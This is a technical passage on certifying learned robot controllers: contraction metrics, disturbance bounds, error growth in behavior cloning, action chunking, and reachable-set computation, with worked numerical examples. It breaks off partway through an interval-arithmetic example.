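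Part of this conservatism is avoidable when M is constant. For the matrix with diagonal entries 12 and 1, with c = 0.4 and D = 0.01, the formula gives a radius of 0.087. But R is also at most 0.087, and a deviation in x₁ alone is multiplied by 3.5 in R, so x₁ never deviates by more than 0.025. If the only obstacle is a wall that limits x₁, the radius to compare with the margin is 0.025.

### Finding a metric, and checking it

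Everything above requires a suitable M. Lohmiller and Slotine acknowledged this in *Higher-Order Nonlinear Contraction Analysis* (2005), where they looked for ways to simplify or avoid the search for one. For small systems, a person can find M by hand, as Preciado did for the diagonal matrix.

The next option is *semidefinite programming*, which optimizes over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. For a fixed closed loop, the contraction condition is linear in M, so a mixture of two valid metrics is also valid and the search can't get stuck in a local optimum. The condition must hold at infinitely many states. For polynomial dynamics, the *sum-of-squares* method ensures this by writing the relevant expression as a sum of squares, which can't be negative anywhere. The method scales poorly as variables are added. Controllers built from such a metric may also have to find a shortest path at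 every step. In Sun and colleagues' comparison on a simulated quadrotor, this took 12.6 ms per step, against 0.40 ms for their neural network.

Sun and colleagues removed both limits in 2020 by learning the metric together with the controller. They drew 130,000 random combinations of state, reference state and reference command, without simulating any runs, and penalized the two networks wherever the contraction condition failed. With that penalty alone, the condition held at about 1% of the points. It held at nearly 100% after they added two further conditions from control theory as hints.

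Satisfying the condition at nearly 100% of sampled points does not prove that it holds everywhere, so Sun and colleagues also check it on a grid. Let L be their bound on how fast the condition's largest eigenvalue can change. If the eigenvalue is below −L·τ at every grid point, and every state is within τ of a grid point, then it is negative everywhere. For a simple car model, L was 616.8, so even with τ = 0.001 the eigenvalue has to be below −0.62 at every grid point. The model passed this check in a region where the state differs from the reference by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. However, one ingredient of L was the largest slope found at 10,000 random points. The true maximum could be larger, so L may be too small.

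In *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (2024, first released in 2023), Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan trained the networks to make the tube small. They learned a number α such that, if the actual and planned trajectories start at the same state, the deviation is at most α times the largest disturbance. The user can choose which variables the deviation includes. Including only position gave much smaller tubes than the √(b/a) formula. For a simulated planar drone among obstacles, a planner found a safe route with the new tube but not with the old one. The simulated errors stayed well inside the new tubes, but the tubes were not fully proved because the conditions failed at a fraction of the training and test points.

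More recent work checks whole boxes of states at once. Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, starts from a range for each state variable and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. This gives a range for each entry of the matrix in the contraction condition over the whole box, and a single eigenvalue calculation then covers every state in it. If the ranges are too loose, the method splits the box. For an inverted pendulum, Davydov trained a controller and metric that provably satisfy the condition.

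This eigenvalue test replaces the off-diagonal entries with their largest absolute values, which again discards their signs. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, instead use an exact test of the matrix ranges. For ten state variables, it takes 1,024 eigenvalue calculations instead of the more than 10³⁰ that the obvious method would need. They also rearrange the condition so that each quantity appears fewer times, because interval arithmetic treats every appearance as varying independently. They trained and certified a controller for a ten-variable quadrotor model in about 11 minutes. The certificate covers positions within 10 m of the center along each axis, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis, and roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees.

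The certificate is an advance on grids and establishes that runs converge, but it doesn't yet give a narrow tube. The metric's bounds are a = 1 and b = 50 and the rate is c = 0.1, so the radius is (√50/0.1)D, or about 71D. A disturbance of 0.01 per second therefore allows a deviation of 0.71.

In Preciado's experiments, much of the difficulty lay in checking the metric. The method alternates between training a metric and testing it on a grid, adding failed points to the training data. With polynomial metrics and a fine grid of 2,001 × 2,001 points, 19 of 20 attempts at the two-variable example succeeded. With 121 × 121 points and a fixed training target, 19 of 20 stalled, because the target was weaker than the coarse grid requires. A metric that fails this check may still be valid. If the ratio behind these results stayed the same in higher dimensions, a uniform grid would need about 250,000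 points for two variables, 2.4 × 10¹¹ for four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ for six. Neural metrics needed an even finer grid, and 13 of 20 passed. The constant matrix with 12 and 1 already certifies the two-variable system, with a factor √(b/a) of about 3.5, compared with about 6.5 for the typical learned polynomial metric. It seems wise to try a constant matrix before training a metric.

All these checks apply to a model of the robot. Preciado shows that contraction carries over to the real dynamics if the model's error is small enough in both size and slope. A small error can still have a large slope. For example, an error of 0.001·sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1, which can destroy contraction. One way to avoid requiring a small slope is to keep the model's contraction rate and treat the error as a disturbance, so that only its size matters. If the nominal run is a recording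 of the real robot, both runs contain the error, so its size counts twice.

### Discrepancy functions and funnels

If a single λ is used for the whole run, it has to be the largest λ of any step. Suppose a loop expands with λ = 1.05 for 20 steps, while the robot passes through a doorway, and then contracts with λ = 0.9 for another 20. With w = 0.01 m, using 1.05 throughout gives a final radius of 1.21 m. Applying the recursion with each step's own λ gives 0.33 m at the halfway point and 0.13 m at the end.

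When no contraction metric exists for the whole region, software can bound the Jacobian near the nominal run over a short interval, extend the tube, and repeat. Disturbances need their own term, as in the recursion. The resulting bound is often tighter than a global one, but it applies only to runs near that trajectory. Either this bound or a contraction bound can serve as the discrepancy function in Duggirala and colleagues' method.

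A *funnel* is also specific to one trajectory. It is a region V(x, t) ≤ ρ(t), where V measures the deviation from the nominal state at time t and ρ sets the size. If V can't rise faster than ρ when the state is on the boundary, no run that starts inside can leave. The check has to cover all allowed disturbances, but only at boundary states. Runs inside the funnel needn't approach each other. A funnel can also be long in the direction of travel and narrow sideways, which suits a doorway better than a ball.

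A common method takes V from a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for the linearized system, and verifies the boundary condition with sums of squares. Sharma and colleagues point out that each new trajectory then needs a new tube. A contraction metric for tracking covers every feasible reference trajectory whose tube stays inside the verified region. A factory robot that repeats one motion all day gains little from that generality, so a funnel may be the better choice. A drone that replans every second has no time to compute a new funnel for each plan, so it can only use funnels from a library computed in advance.

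### Staying where the inequality holds

This reasoning is circular. The one-step inequality usually holds only in some region around the nominal run, so using it requires knowing that the perturbed run is in that region. We know this only from the tube, which is itself derived from the inequality.

Induction avoids this circularity. We first compute the radii r_t as if the inequality held everywhere, then check that the ball of radius r_t around the nominal state lies inside the verified region at every step. The perturbed run starts within δ₀ of the nominal state, so it starts in the first ball. If the perturbed state is in the ball at step t, then so is the line segment between it and the nominal state. The inequality therefore holds for that step, and the perturbed state is within r_{t+1} of the nominal state at step t+1.

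Suppose the verified region extends 0.20 m from the nominal run and λ = 0.9. With w = 0.01 m, the radius never exceeds 0.10 m, so the bound holds at every step. With w = 0.03 m, the radius is 0.195 m at step 10 and 0.206 m at step 11, and the formula approaches a limit of 0.30 m. The bound at step 11 still holds because the step that led there began inside the region, but the bounds for later steps, including the 0.30 m limit, are unproved. The largest w for which the bound holds over a run of any length is 0.20 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.02 m.

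A bigger region can give a looser bound, because λ tends to get worse farther from the nominal run. In Preciado's two-variable system, ordinary distance shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − B as long as |x₁| ≤ B. When the nominal run rests at the origin and D = 0.09, a guess that deviations stay below 0.5 gives a rate of 0.5 and a radius of 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. This fits inside the guess, so 0.18 is proved. But if runs stay within 0.18, the rate is 0.82 and the radius is about 0.11. Repeating this brings the radius down to 0.10. A guess of 0.05 fails because the resulting radius, 0.095, is larger than the guess. For D above 0.25, every guess fails because of the use of ordinary distance, not because of the system itself. A direct calculation for D = 0.3 shows that x₁ never deviates by more than 0.3 and x₂ never by more than 0.39.

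With a state-dependent metric, the shortest path between the two runs may be curved, and it also has to stay in the region. For runs without disturbances, Harapanahalli and colleagues show that if an ordinary ball of radius r around the nominal state always fits in the region, the guarantee covers initial states within √(a/b)·r of the nominal one. For their quadrotor, a ball of radius 1 permits an initial error of 0.14. With disturbances, the full radius √(b/a)·D/c also has to fit in the region.

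Both runs must stay in the region, and Preciado stresses that every run starting on the path between them must stay in too. Runs can leave a region even if the contraction condition holds there. In the two-variable example, a run that starts at the corner (2, 2) immediately leaves through the top of the verified box. Some of Harapanahalli and colleagues' simulated quadrotor runs also left the verified region. They came back and converged, but the certificate didn't guarantee that they would.

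### Motors at their limit

Feedback shrinks errors only as long as the motors can deliver the correction. In the earlier loop, the physics enlarges errors by 5% and the controller subtracts 15%. If the motors can correct at most 0.03 m per step, they reach that limit at an error of 0.20 m. Errors within the 0.10 m tube stay well below that, so the limit doesn't affect them.

Suppose the nominal run already uses two-thirds of the motor's range in the direction of the correction. That leaves only 0.01 m per step for correction, and the controller reaches this limit when the error is 0.067 m. A steady push of 0.01 m per step produces that error in 11 steps. From then on, the push cancels the whole correction and the error grows by 5% per step. It passes the 0.12 m margin at step 23 and keeps growing. The formula still gives 0.10 m because it uses λ = 0.9, which assumes the motor can always apply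 the full correction.

So the verified region has to exclude states where the motors saturate, or the analysis has to include the limit in the closed loop, which makes λ worse. Sharma and colleagues' method also produces tubes for the commands, which bound how far the controller's output departs from the nominal command. A planner can then keep the nominal command at least that far from the motors' limits. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave bounded commands to future work, so their certificate assumes that the quadrotor can execute any command the network outputs.

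### Contact

Impacts violate the inequality more severely. Two identical balls that hit the floor at 3 m/s, one a millisecond after the other, are 3 mm apart and have almost the same velocity just before the first impact. If they bounce back at the same speed, their velocities differ by 6 m/s just after it, because one ball is moving up while the other is still moving down. A shorter delay reduces how long this difference lasts but not its size. If the distance includes velocity, no value of λ makes the inequality hold for that step, because an arbitrarily small difference before the impact can become a difference of 6 m/s after it.

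For a bounce, the mismatch ends when the second ball lands. An engineer can compare the runs by number of impacts instead of by time, or use a distance that treats a ball about to bounce as close to one that has just bounced. *Incremental stability of hybrid dynamical systems* (Biemond, Postoyan and colleagues, 2018) covers systems of this type, which combine continuous motion with jumps.

The worse case is a threshold that sends two runs to different places, as when a walking robot's foot either clears the edge of a step or catches it. A derivative test can miss this. In Pfrommer and colleagues' rotating example, the Jacobian shrinks every displacement by the same factor everywhere except on the dividing line, so checking random states reveals no problem. Tu and colleagues list piecewise linear systems among their examples of contraction, provided that one constant metric works for all the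 pieces, but the pieces also have to match at the boundary. The rotating system meets the metric condition but is not contracting, because its two pieces don't match along the dividing line. When the pieces don't match, as is often the case with contact, the tube has to stay entirely on one side of the threshold or split into two tubes that each pass the margin test.

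## Bounding disturbances and the learned policy's error

The tube formula takes the disturbance bound w as given. With λ = 0.9, each millimeter added to w adds a centimeter to the radius, so a careless estimate of w can make the tube too wide even when λ is estimated carefully. The bound usually covers external forces, model errors, sensor errors, and the difference between the learned policy's commands and those of the controller it imitates.

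### Converting each source to state units

These errors have different units, but w is the distance they can move the next state. Suppose the doorway robot receives ten velocity commands per second. As before, the physics enlarges any deviation from the nominal run by 5% per step, and the controller subtracts 15% of it.

| Source | Size | Conversion | Share of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side wind | drift of 0.03 m/s | × 0.1 s | 3 mm |
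| Model error | velocity off by 0.02 m/s | × 0.1 s | 2 mm |
| Sensor error | position off by 0.02 m | × 0.15 | 3 mm |
| Policy error | command off by 0.02 m/s | × 0.1 s | 2 mm |

The total is 10 mm, the w of the earlier examples.

A sensor error affects the robot through the command, so only 15% of it reaches the state in each step. If the sensor is always wrong by the same 20 mm, each step adds 3 mm of error, and the robot settles 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 mm off its path, which is more than the sensor error itself. A policy that works from camera images has no reading in meters, so engineers have to measure how much its command changes when the lighting or camera angle changes.

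Forces need more care when the state includes speed. A force of 4 N on a 20 kg robot accelerates it by 0.2 m/s². In a tenth of a second, this changes the speed by 0.02 m/s but the position by only 1 mm, so w should represent the force mostly in its speed component.

The same error is easy to count twice. If λ describes the learned policy's own closed loop, it already includes the policy's error, so the last row of the table is unnecessary. If engineers measured the policy's error on the real robot with its real sensors, that measurement already includes some of the sensor error.

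### Why the sum is too large

Adding the four shares gives a safe bound, because the combined push can't be larger than their sum. It equals that sum only if all four errors are at their maximum in the same step and point the same way.

Some of this excess can be removed without weakening the guarantee. If the wind can only push sideways and the model error only affects forward motion, their bounds of 3 mm and 2 mm combine to √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 mm instead of 5 mm. The bound can also change from step to step. If the wind stops at the doorway, which the robot passes at step 40, w is 7 mm from then on, and the radius falls from just under 0.10 m at the door frame to 0.07 m at the disc.

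The root sum of squares of all four shares is 5.1 mm, which is the typical size of the total error if the individual errors are independent and average zero. Because it is not a worst-case bound, it belongs only in a probabilistic certificate, and even there it is invalid if a sensor is miscalibrated.

### Bounding model error from data

Engineers know a model's error only at the states and commands they recorded. To bound it anywhere else, they need a limit on how fast the error can change. A *Lipschitz constant* L is such a limit. If the state and command together change by a distance d, the error changes by at most L·d.

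In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use this to bound the error over a whole region. Let e be the largest error at any recorded point in the region, and let b be the greatest distance from any point of the region to the nearest recorded one. The error is at most L·b + e everywhere in the region. In their one-dimensional illustration, L = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, so the bound is about 0.186. More data reduces b, but reducing e requires a better model.

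L also has to be estimated from data, which is difficult because the largest slope in a sample is usually too small. Knuth and colleagues draw many batches of sample pairs and record the largest slope in each. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, such batch maxima can follow only three families of distribution when the batches are very large. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end, which is an estimate of L if the recorded maxima fit that distribution. They then add an allowance so that the estimate exceeds the true L with a chosen probability, 97.5% in their experiments. Their method needs three such constants, so the whole guarantee holds with probability 0.975³, or about 93%.

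Even that figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches. A statistical test can't prove that the fit is good, though it can reject a bad one. If no sample lands on a narrow strip of wet floor, the maxima don't reflect it. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics, because two samples with the same input and different outputs have an infinite slope between them.

The remaining 7% is the probability that the sampling produced a constant that is too small, not a failure rate per run. If the constant is too small, the bound is wrong in every run, and the robot may fail each time it crosses the same part of the state space. Otherwise, the guarantee holds for all runs of any length.

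Knuth and colleagues' planner keeps the robot in a *trusted domain*, the set of states and commands within a fixed distance of the training data. According to the model, their feedback completely cancels the previous deviation in each step, which amounts to λ = 0, so the tube radius equals the model-error bound. This feedback requires at least as many independent commands as state variables, which a robot arm under velocity control has and a car does not. In a two-dimensional test with 70 start-goal pairs, the bound was 0.215 and the largest deviation was 0.199. For a simulated quadrotor, the bound was 0.134, more than ten times the largest deviation of about 0.01.

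A planner that ignored the trusted domain did far worse. In the quadrotor test, its plans led to an average maximum deviation of 10.6 with feedback and 4.3 without. Feedback increased the deviation because it computed corrections from a model that was badly wrong outside that domain.

A single error bound for a whole region has to cover the model's largest error anywhere in that region. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, point out that with a learned model this can make the tube so wide that no plan fits. They instead let the bound vary from point to point. The bound at each point is the smallest value, over all recorded samples, of the error at the sample plus L times the distance to it. They also drop the requirement of one command per state variable, and apply the method to systems with up to 22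 state variables.

The price is that the disturbance now depends on the deviation. A robot that drifts away from the nominal run may also drift away from the data, and its feedback uses commands the plan did not include. In the notation of the recursion, let m be the model-error bound on the nominal run, and suppose the feedback command is at most k times the deviation. Then

e_{t+1} ≤ λ·e_t + m + L·(1 + k)·e_t,

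so the effective contraction rate is λ + L(1 + k). With λ = 0.9, m = 5 mm, L = 0.03 and k = 0.15, it rises to about 0.935 and the limit of the radius goes from 50 mm to 76 mm. With L = 0.09 the effective rate exceeds 1 and no finite limit remains, even though the model is just as accurate on the nominal run.

### When a push exceeds the bound

A certificate doesn't cover a run in which some push exceeds w, but the recursion still holds if we replace w with the actual size of that push. The effect of each push fades, so one oversized push widens the tube only temporarily.

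Suppose the doorway robot's tube has reached a radius of 0.10 m, and someone bumps the robot by 0.05 m in one step where the certificate allowed 0.01 m. The radius jumps to 0.14 m, above the margin of 0.12 m. The excess over 0.10 m shrinks by 10% per step, so the radius is below 0.12 m again after seven steps. If this happens in the middle of the drive, where the robot has far more than 0.14 m of clearance, the guarantee still holds. If it happens just before the stop, the robot may end outside the disc.

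For this robot, a single push of up to 0.03 m, three times the bound, does no harm. A small but lasting increase is more dangerous. If every push can be 0.012 m instead of 0.01 m, as in a steady wind 20% stronger than assumed, the radius approaches 0.12 m and the whole margin is gone.

These bounds apply only while the robot stays where the contraction inequality holds and the motors can deliver the correction. If the verified region extends 0.20 m from the nominal run, a bump of more than 0.11 m can push the robot outside it, and the certificate then doesn't guarantee that the robot will return.

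### Training error is measured in the wrong place

Many robot policies learn by *behavior cloning*, in which an expert, human or automatic, performs the task and a network learns to predict the expert's command from the state. Even a low prediction error on held-out demonstrations is the wrong number to use in w, because it is an average, whereas a worst-case bound needs a maximum, and because it covers only states that the expert visited.

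Write π* for the expert, π̂ for the learned policy, and f(x, u) for the state that follows x under command u. Then

f(x, π̂(x)) = f(x, π*(x) + [π̂(x) − π*(x)]).

A run of the learned policy is therefore a run of the expert's loop with the bracketed term as the disturbance. But that term has to be evaluated at the states the learned policy visits, where there may be no demonstrations.

The expert's run can also be treated as a run of the *learned* policy's loop, with the same difference between the policies as a disturbance but the opposite sign. The difference is then evaluated at the expert's states, where the training error was measured, so the error on demonstrations bounds the deviation if the learned policy's loop contracts. If only the expert's loop contracts, that error bounds the deviation only if something else limits the policy's error near the expert's states. In practice, according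 to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), success in the closed loop depends on whether the demonstrations include the states the robot encounters.

Suppose the expert guiding the doorway robot never leaves the nominal path during the demonstrations. A policy that has learned the expert's 15% correction and one that has learned no correction then have the same training error. If the second policy makes an error of 1 mm per step on the path, the robot is 1 mm off after one step. In the next step, the physics enlarges this deviation to 1.05 mm, and the policy adds another 1 mm error without correcting the first, which makes 2.05 mm. The deviation reaches about 13 mm after ten steps and 2.6 m after a hundred. With the expert's correction and the same error per step, it would never exceed 10 mm.

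In general, let the policy's error be at most ε on the expert's path and grow by at most K for each unit of distance from it. Then

e_{t+1} ≤ λ·e_t + ε + K·e_t.

If λ + K is less than 1, the deviation stays below ε/(1 − λ − K). If λ + K is greater than 1, the deviation may grow exponentially. The training error on the path gives ε but no information about K. In the example, K = 0.15 raises the rate from the expert's 0.90 to 1.05.

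Tu and colleagues prove that fitting the demonstrations can't rule this out. In their example, the physics doubles two state variables at each step, and the expert cancels both. Only about one start in m involves the second variable, where m is the number of demonstrations, so there is at least an 18% chance that no demonstration includes such a start. A policy that cancels only the first variable then has zero training error, but its deviation doubles at every step from a start that involves the second. Averaged over all starts, the error still grows like 2ᵀ/m for a run of T steps.

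### What the expert's stability buys

If the learned policy has to be as stable as the expert, Tu and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed. For a contracting expert, the bound does not depend on the length of the run, and halving the error quadruples it. For the loop with the cubic restoring pull in the previous section, which barely corrects small deviations, halving the error multiplies the bound by 64, and doubling the length of the run multiplies it by about 40. Fewer demonstrations may be enough in practice.

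Their simulations follow the same pattern. They cloned experts for a family of ten-dimensional systems in which a larger parameter p means the loop corrects small deviations more weakly. Every case used 250 demonstrations of 100 steps. The median final deviation from the expert was 0.34 at p = 1 and 2.07 at p = 5. Penalizing instability during training reduced these to 0.15 and 1.90.

The standard way to collect data at the states the learned policy reaches is *DAgger* (data aggregation). As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes, engineers run the learned policy, ask the expert for the right command at the states it reached, add these labels to the training data, and retrain. In Tu and colleagues' test, DAgger made little difference at p = 1, where the final deviation was 0.32. At p = 5 it cut the deviation by more than half, to 0.95. Labels from off the path help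 most when the loop doesn't bring the robot back by itself.

### The lower bound for continuous actions

DAgger requires an expert who stays available. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that without such an expert, stable dynamics do not guarantee that the learned policy's errors stay small.

Their assumptions are very favorable. The physics is smooth, noise-free, and exponentially incrementally stable even without a controller. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the closed loop under the expert is also exponentially incrementally stable. The learner gets n demonstrations but doesn't know the physics and can't experiment. The learned policy must be "simple", meaning that its average command varies smoothly with the current state and depends on nothing else, and that any random noise it adds has the same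 distribution in every state.

For some families of such problems, a learner can make the error on the expert's states as small as a constant times ε_n, which shrinks as n grows. But whichever method produces the simple policy, some problem in the family has an execution error of at least a constant times

1.05ᴴ · ε_n,

where H is the number of steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how sharply the policy may vary. Over 100 steps 1.05ᴴ is about 130, and over 200 steps about 17,000. The result covers offline reinforcement learning and every other method that uses only the demonstrations, because it restricts the policy and not the way of finding it.

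The core of the proof is a pair of two-variable systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one choice of the free parameter, they are

first system: x₁ → 1.4x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂ → −0.6x₁ + 0.2x₂ + u₂

second system: x₁ → −0.9x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₁, x₂ → 0.2x₂ + u₂.

Each has an expert that brings x₁ to zero in one step. The first expert uses u₁ = −1.4x₁ − 0.6x₂ and u₂ = 0.6x₁, and the second uses u₁ = 0.9x₁ − 0.6x₂. If every demonstration starts with x₁ = 0, x₁ stays at zero, and the demonstrations from either expert show only u₁ = −0.6x₂.

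If the learned policy responds with a·x₁ when a small error makes x₁ nonzero, each step multiplies the size of x₁ by |1.4 + a| in the first system and |a − 0.9| in the second. The larger of these factors is smallest at a = −0.25, where both equal 1.15. So whatever the value of a, the error grows by 15% or more per step in at least one of the systems. Both systems would be stable with no commands. The first is stable without control only because x₂ pulls x₁ back, and a policy that copies the expert's −0.6x₂ exactly cancels that pull.

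If the problem contained only these linear experts, a learner could copy them perfectly. The full construction therefore adds a second region of starting states, where the expert's command is a curved function that n demonstrations determine only to within about ε_n. The learner's first command from this region is slightly wrong, which produces the error in x₁ that then grows.

Errors accumulate differently when actions are discrete. A policy that chooses chess moves can match the expert exactly most of the time, and earlier theory shows that its errors then grow at most polynomially with the length of the run. A learned steering angle may be close to the expert's, but it almost never matches exactly.

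The theorem concerns the worst member of a family, so it doesn't imply that a typical robot arm behaves this way. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know the physics. If the physics were known, one could consider only policies that stabilize the system. But the theorem does rule out a general argument that stable physics, a stable expert and small training error imply small execution error, which is the kind of argument a certificate for a cloned policy would need.

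### Policies that escape it

The first theorem does not cover policies that are not smooth, use memory, or have randomness that depends on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single variable that the physics multiplies by either +ρ or −ρ in each step, where ρ > 1 and the learner doesn't know the sign. Any smooth, deterministic policy amplifies small errors in one of the two cases. A policy with memory can compare two successive states, work out the sign and cancel the error. A policy that guesses the sign at random in each step can also cancel the error, and does so as soon as it guesses right. The probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is 1 in 1,024, but the error would be very large by then.

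A second theorem covers smooth policies with more general randomness, such as mixtures of strategies. These policies may avoid exponential error growth, but their execution error still shrinks more slowly than their training error as data is added.

If the physics is unstable without a controller and the system has enough state variables, the factor becomes 2ᴴ for any policy, even one that has memory, acts randomly or is trained with a different algorithm. Avoiding this factor requires better data. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary cloning is enough if the expert's demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the path, and that the error then grows only linearly in H.

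They also trained policies on the hard stable example. As training went on, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error in execution rose. Random commands did better over long runs than every learned policy because they did not disrupt the stable physics. A diffusion policy, which generates commands by removing noise step by step, did better than ordinary cloning, and executing its commands in blocks of four or eight improved it further.

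### Action chunks

Zhang, Pfrommer, Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) turned these escapes into two practical methods in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. One is *action chunking*, already common in robotics. The policy looks at the state once and outputs the next ℓ commands, which the robot executes without checking the state again.

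This helps if the physics alone shrinks deviations. Suppose the physics does so by a factor ρ per step. Suppose also that the policy, run on whatever model of the physics it has implicitly learned, is equally stable, and that its command changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state. Consider two runs that are a distance e apart when a chunk begins. The initial difference fades to ρ^ℓ·e by the end. The two sequences of commands also differ, by at most L·e at first and by less and less after that, and the physics fades the effect of each difference from then on. Adding everything up, the distance at the end of the chunk is at most

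ρ^ℓ · (1 + L·ℓ/ρ) · e.

With ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, a one-step chunk can almost double the distance, and a chunk must have at least 35 steps to guarantee that the distance shrinks. In between, the bound rises to about 4.3e near step 9 and then falls.

Zhang and colleagues prove the general version. Once chunks exceed a length that grows only with the logarithm of the constants involved, the execution error is at most a constant times the training error, however long the run. The theorem assumes that the trained policy is stable on its implicit model, which doesn't have to be accurate.

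The tests used a simulated arm that has to hang up a tool, with an automatic expert and full knowledge of the state. Success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks. It rose much less when the policy was trained to predict long chunks but executed only one command at a time, which is consistent with the theory. Arms like this one take position commands, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm to each commanded position, so the system that the policy commands is stable. In a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking failed badly. The doorway robot is also poorly suited to chunking, because its physics enlarges deviations by 5% per step, so 20 steps without feedback multiply any deviation by about 2.7.

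### Noise in the demonstrations

For unstable dynamics, Zhang and colleagues change the data by adding random noise to the commands the robot executes while the expert performs the task. They record the commands the expert intended, without the noise. The noise moves the robot off the path, and the recordings show how the expert brings it back.

This makes K in the earlier inequality measurable. If the demonstrations spread over a distance s around the path and the policy fits them with a typical error of ε, its correction can't be wrong by much more than ε/s. The doorway robot needs K below 0.1, so the spread must be more than about ten times the fitting error. With noise of a fixed size, Zhang and colleagues' bound on the execution error grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of exponentially. The bound requires the expert's loop to be stable and the physics and both policies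 to be smooth. Policy errors enter through the same commands as the noise, so the directions in which errors grow fastest are also the ones the noise explores most, and the noise doesn't have to reach every direction in the state space.

Some demonstrations should be free of noise, because on a nonlinear system even noise that averages zero shifts the average path. A policy trained only on noisy runs can therefore be slightly wrong on the clean one, however much data it has. It matters even more to record the command the expert intended rather than the noisy command the system received. On a simulated running robot, training on the noisy commands ruined the policy at a noise level where training on the intended ones improved it. With a mix of clean and noisy demonstrations, one round of data collection did about as well as DAgger, which needs repeated access to the expert. Zhang and colleagues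 acknowledge that adding noise to an expert's commands may be unacceptable in very delicate work.

### Does the physics really absorb errors?

Chunking raises success rates, but it may not do so through the mechanism in the theorem. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunked policies with *delayed* policies, which compute a new command at every step but from an observation several steps old. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, single-step policies succeeded in 68.9% of runs, chunked ones in 89.2% and delayed ones in 94.0%. So chunks are not necessary for the improvement on these tasks.

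Part of the reason is that human demonstrators pause, for example when they take hold of a drawer handle, and a policy that sees only the present can't tell how long the pause has lasted. Also, older observations come from earlier in the run, when the robot had drifted less. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the physics neither shrinks nor enlarges differences, chunks and delays of k steps each limit error growth to (k + 1)^(H/k), compared with 2ᴴ for a single-step policy. For H = 100 and k = 10, that is about 10¹⁰ instead of 10³⁰, which is still too large to be useful as a tube radius.

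Delay explains only part of the advantage of chunking. On the tool-hanging task, single-step policies succeeded in 28.0% of runs, delayed ones in 51.6% and chunked ones in 75.2%. Choosing the delay at random at each step brought the success rate to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also acts as an ensemble, a group of predictors whose errors partly cancel. Human pauses can't explain Zhang and colleagues' results, because their expert was automatic and used only the current state. Several mechanisms probably contribute, but only the one that bounds deviations can support a certificate.

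Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested this assumption directly on 12 simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal perturbed one command by about the size of the policy's usual error, replayed the remaining commands unchanged, and measured whether the deviation grew or shrank over 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the deviation shrank fast enough to at least halve in that time, and as unstable if it grew fast enough to at least double. Depending on the task and the source of the states, between 0% and 5.5% were stable and between 3% and 31% were unstable. The rest fell in between or were too uncertain to classify. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped the growth but hardly ever made the deviation clearly shrink.

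Over the first 8 steps alone, between 40% and 85% of states were unstable. The deviation typically rises quickly and then levels off. Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows an initial rise but requires the deviation to fall afterward. Whether it falls may depend on the kind of command. Sending an arm to a given position removes an earlier error, while moving it one centimeter from its current position carries the error forward.

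The large middle group is hard to use for calculating an error bound because it includes both loops that shrink deviations by almost 3% per step and loops that don't shrink them at all. If the doorway robot's policy errs by 2 mm per step, those errors add up over its 85 steps to at most 62 mm at λ = 0.97, which is within its 120 mm margin, but to as much as 170 mm at λ = 1, which exceeds it.

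## Replacing the tube by computed reachable sets

A tube radius is one number per step, so it has to cover the largest deviation in any direction. Suppose disturbances can leave a robot up to 0.13 m ahead of or behind its nominal position, but never more than 0.03 m to the side. The robot can pass safely through a doorway with 0.10 m of clearance on each side, yet a disc of radius 0.13 m around its nominal position overlaps the frame. A weighted distance, like the contraction metrics above, would fix this case, but it can't match the shape of a set of states that is lopsided, bends, or splits in two around a pillar.

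The alternative is to compute the *reachable set*, which contains every state the closed loop can occupy at a given step under the allowed starts and disturbances. The margin test then becomes a direct check. If the set stays clear of the forbidden region until a step at which it lies entirely inside the goal, every run succeeds. (This is stricter than the task. If the robot drives through the goal without stopping, early and late runs may never be inside it at the same step, even though each run gets there.)

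Software can rarely compute the exact reachable set. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) note in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with switching, meaning no algorithm can settle every case. Tools therefore compute a larger set guaranteed to contain the exact one. If the larger set touches the forbidden region, the system may or may not be safe, as after a failed margin test.

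### One step by hand

Take a cart at position x, in meters, which a small network drives toward 0. In each step the cart moves from x to x + u, where u is the command. The network has two *ReLU* neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, x − 1), u = −0.5·h₁ + 0.5·h₂.

The command is −x/2 up to x = 1. Beyond that, the second neuron cancels any further increase, so the command stays at −0.5, as if the motor had reached its limit.

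The cart starts anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. *Interval arithmetic* replaces each number by a range and combines the ranges:

- h₁ lies in [0.8, 1.2], and h₂ in [0, 0.2].
- u is at least −0.5 × 1.2 + 0 = −0.6 and at most −0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.3.
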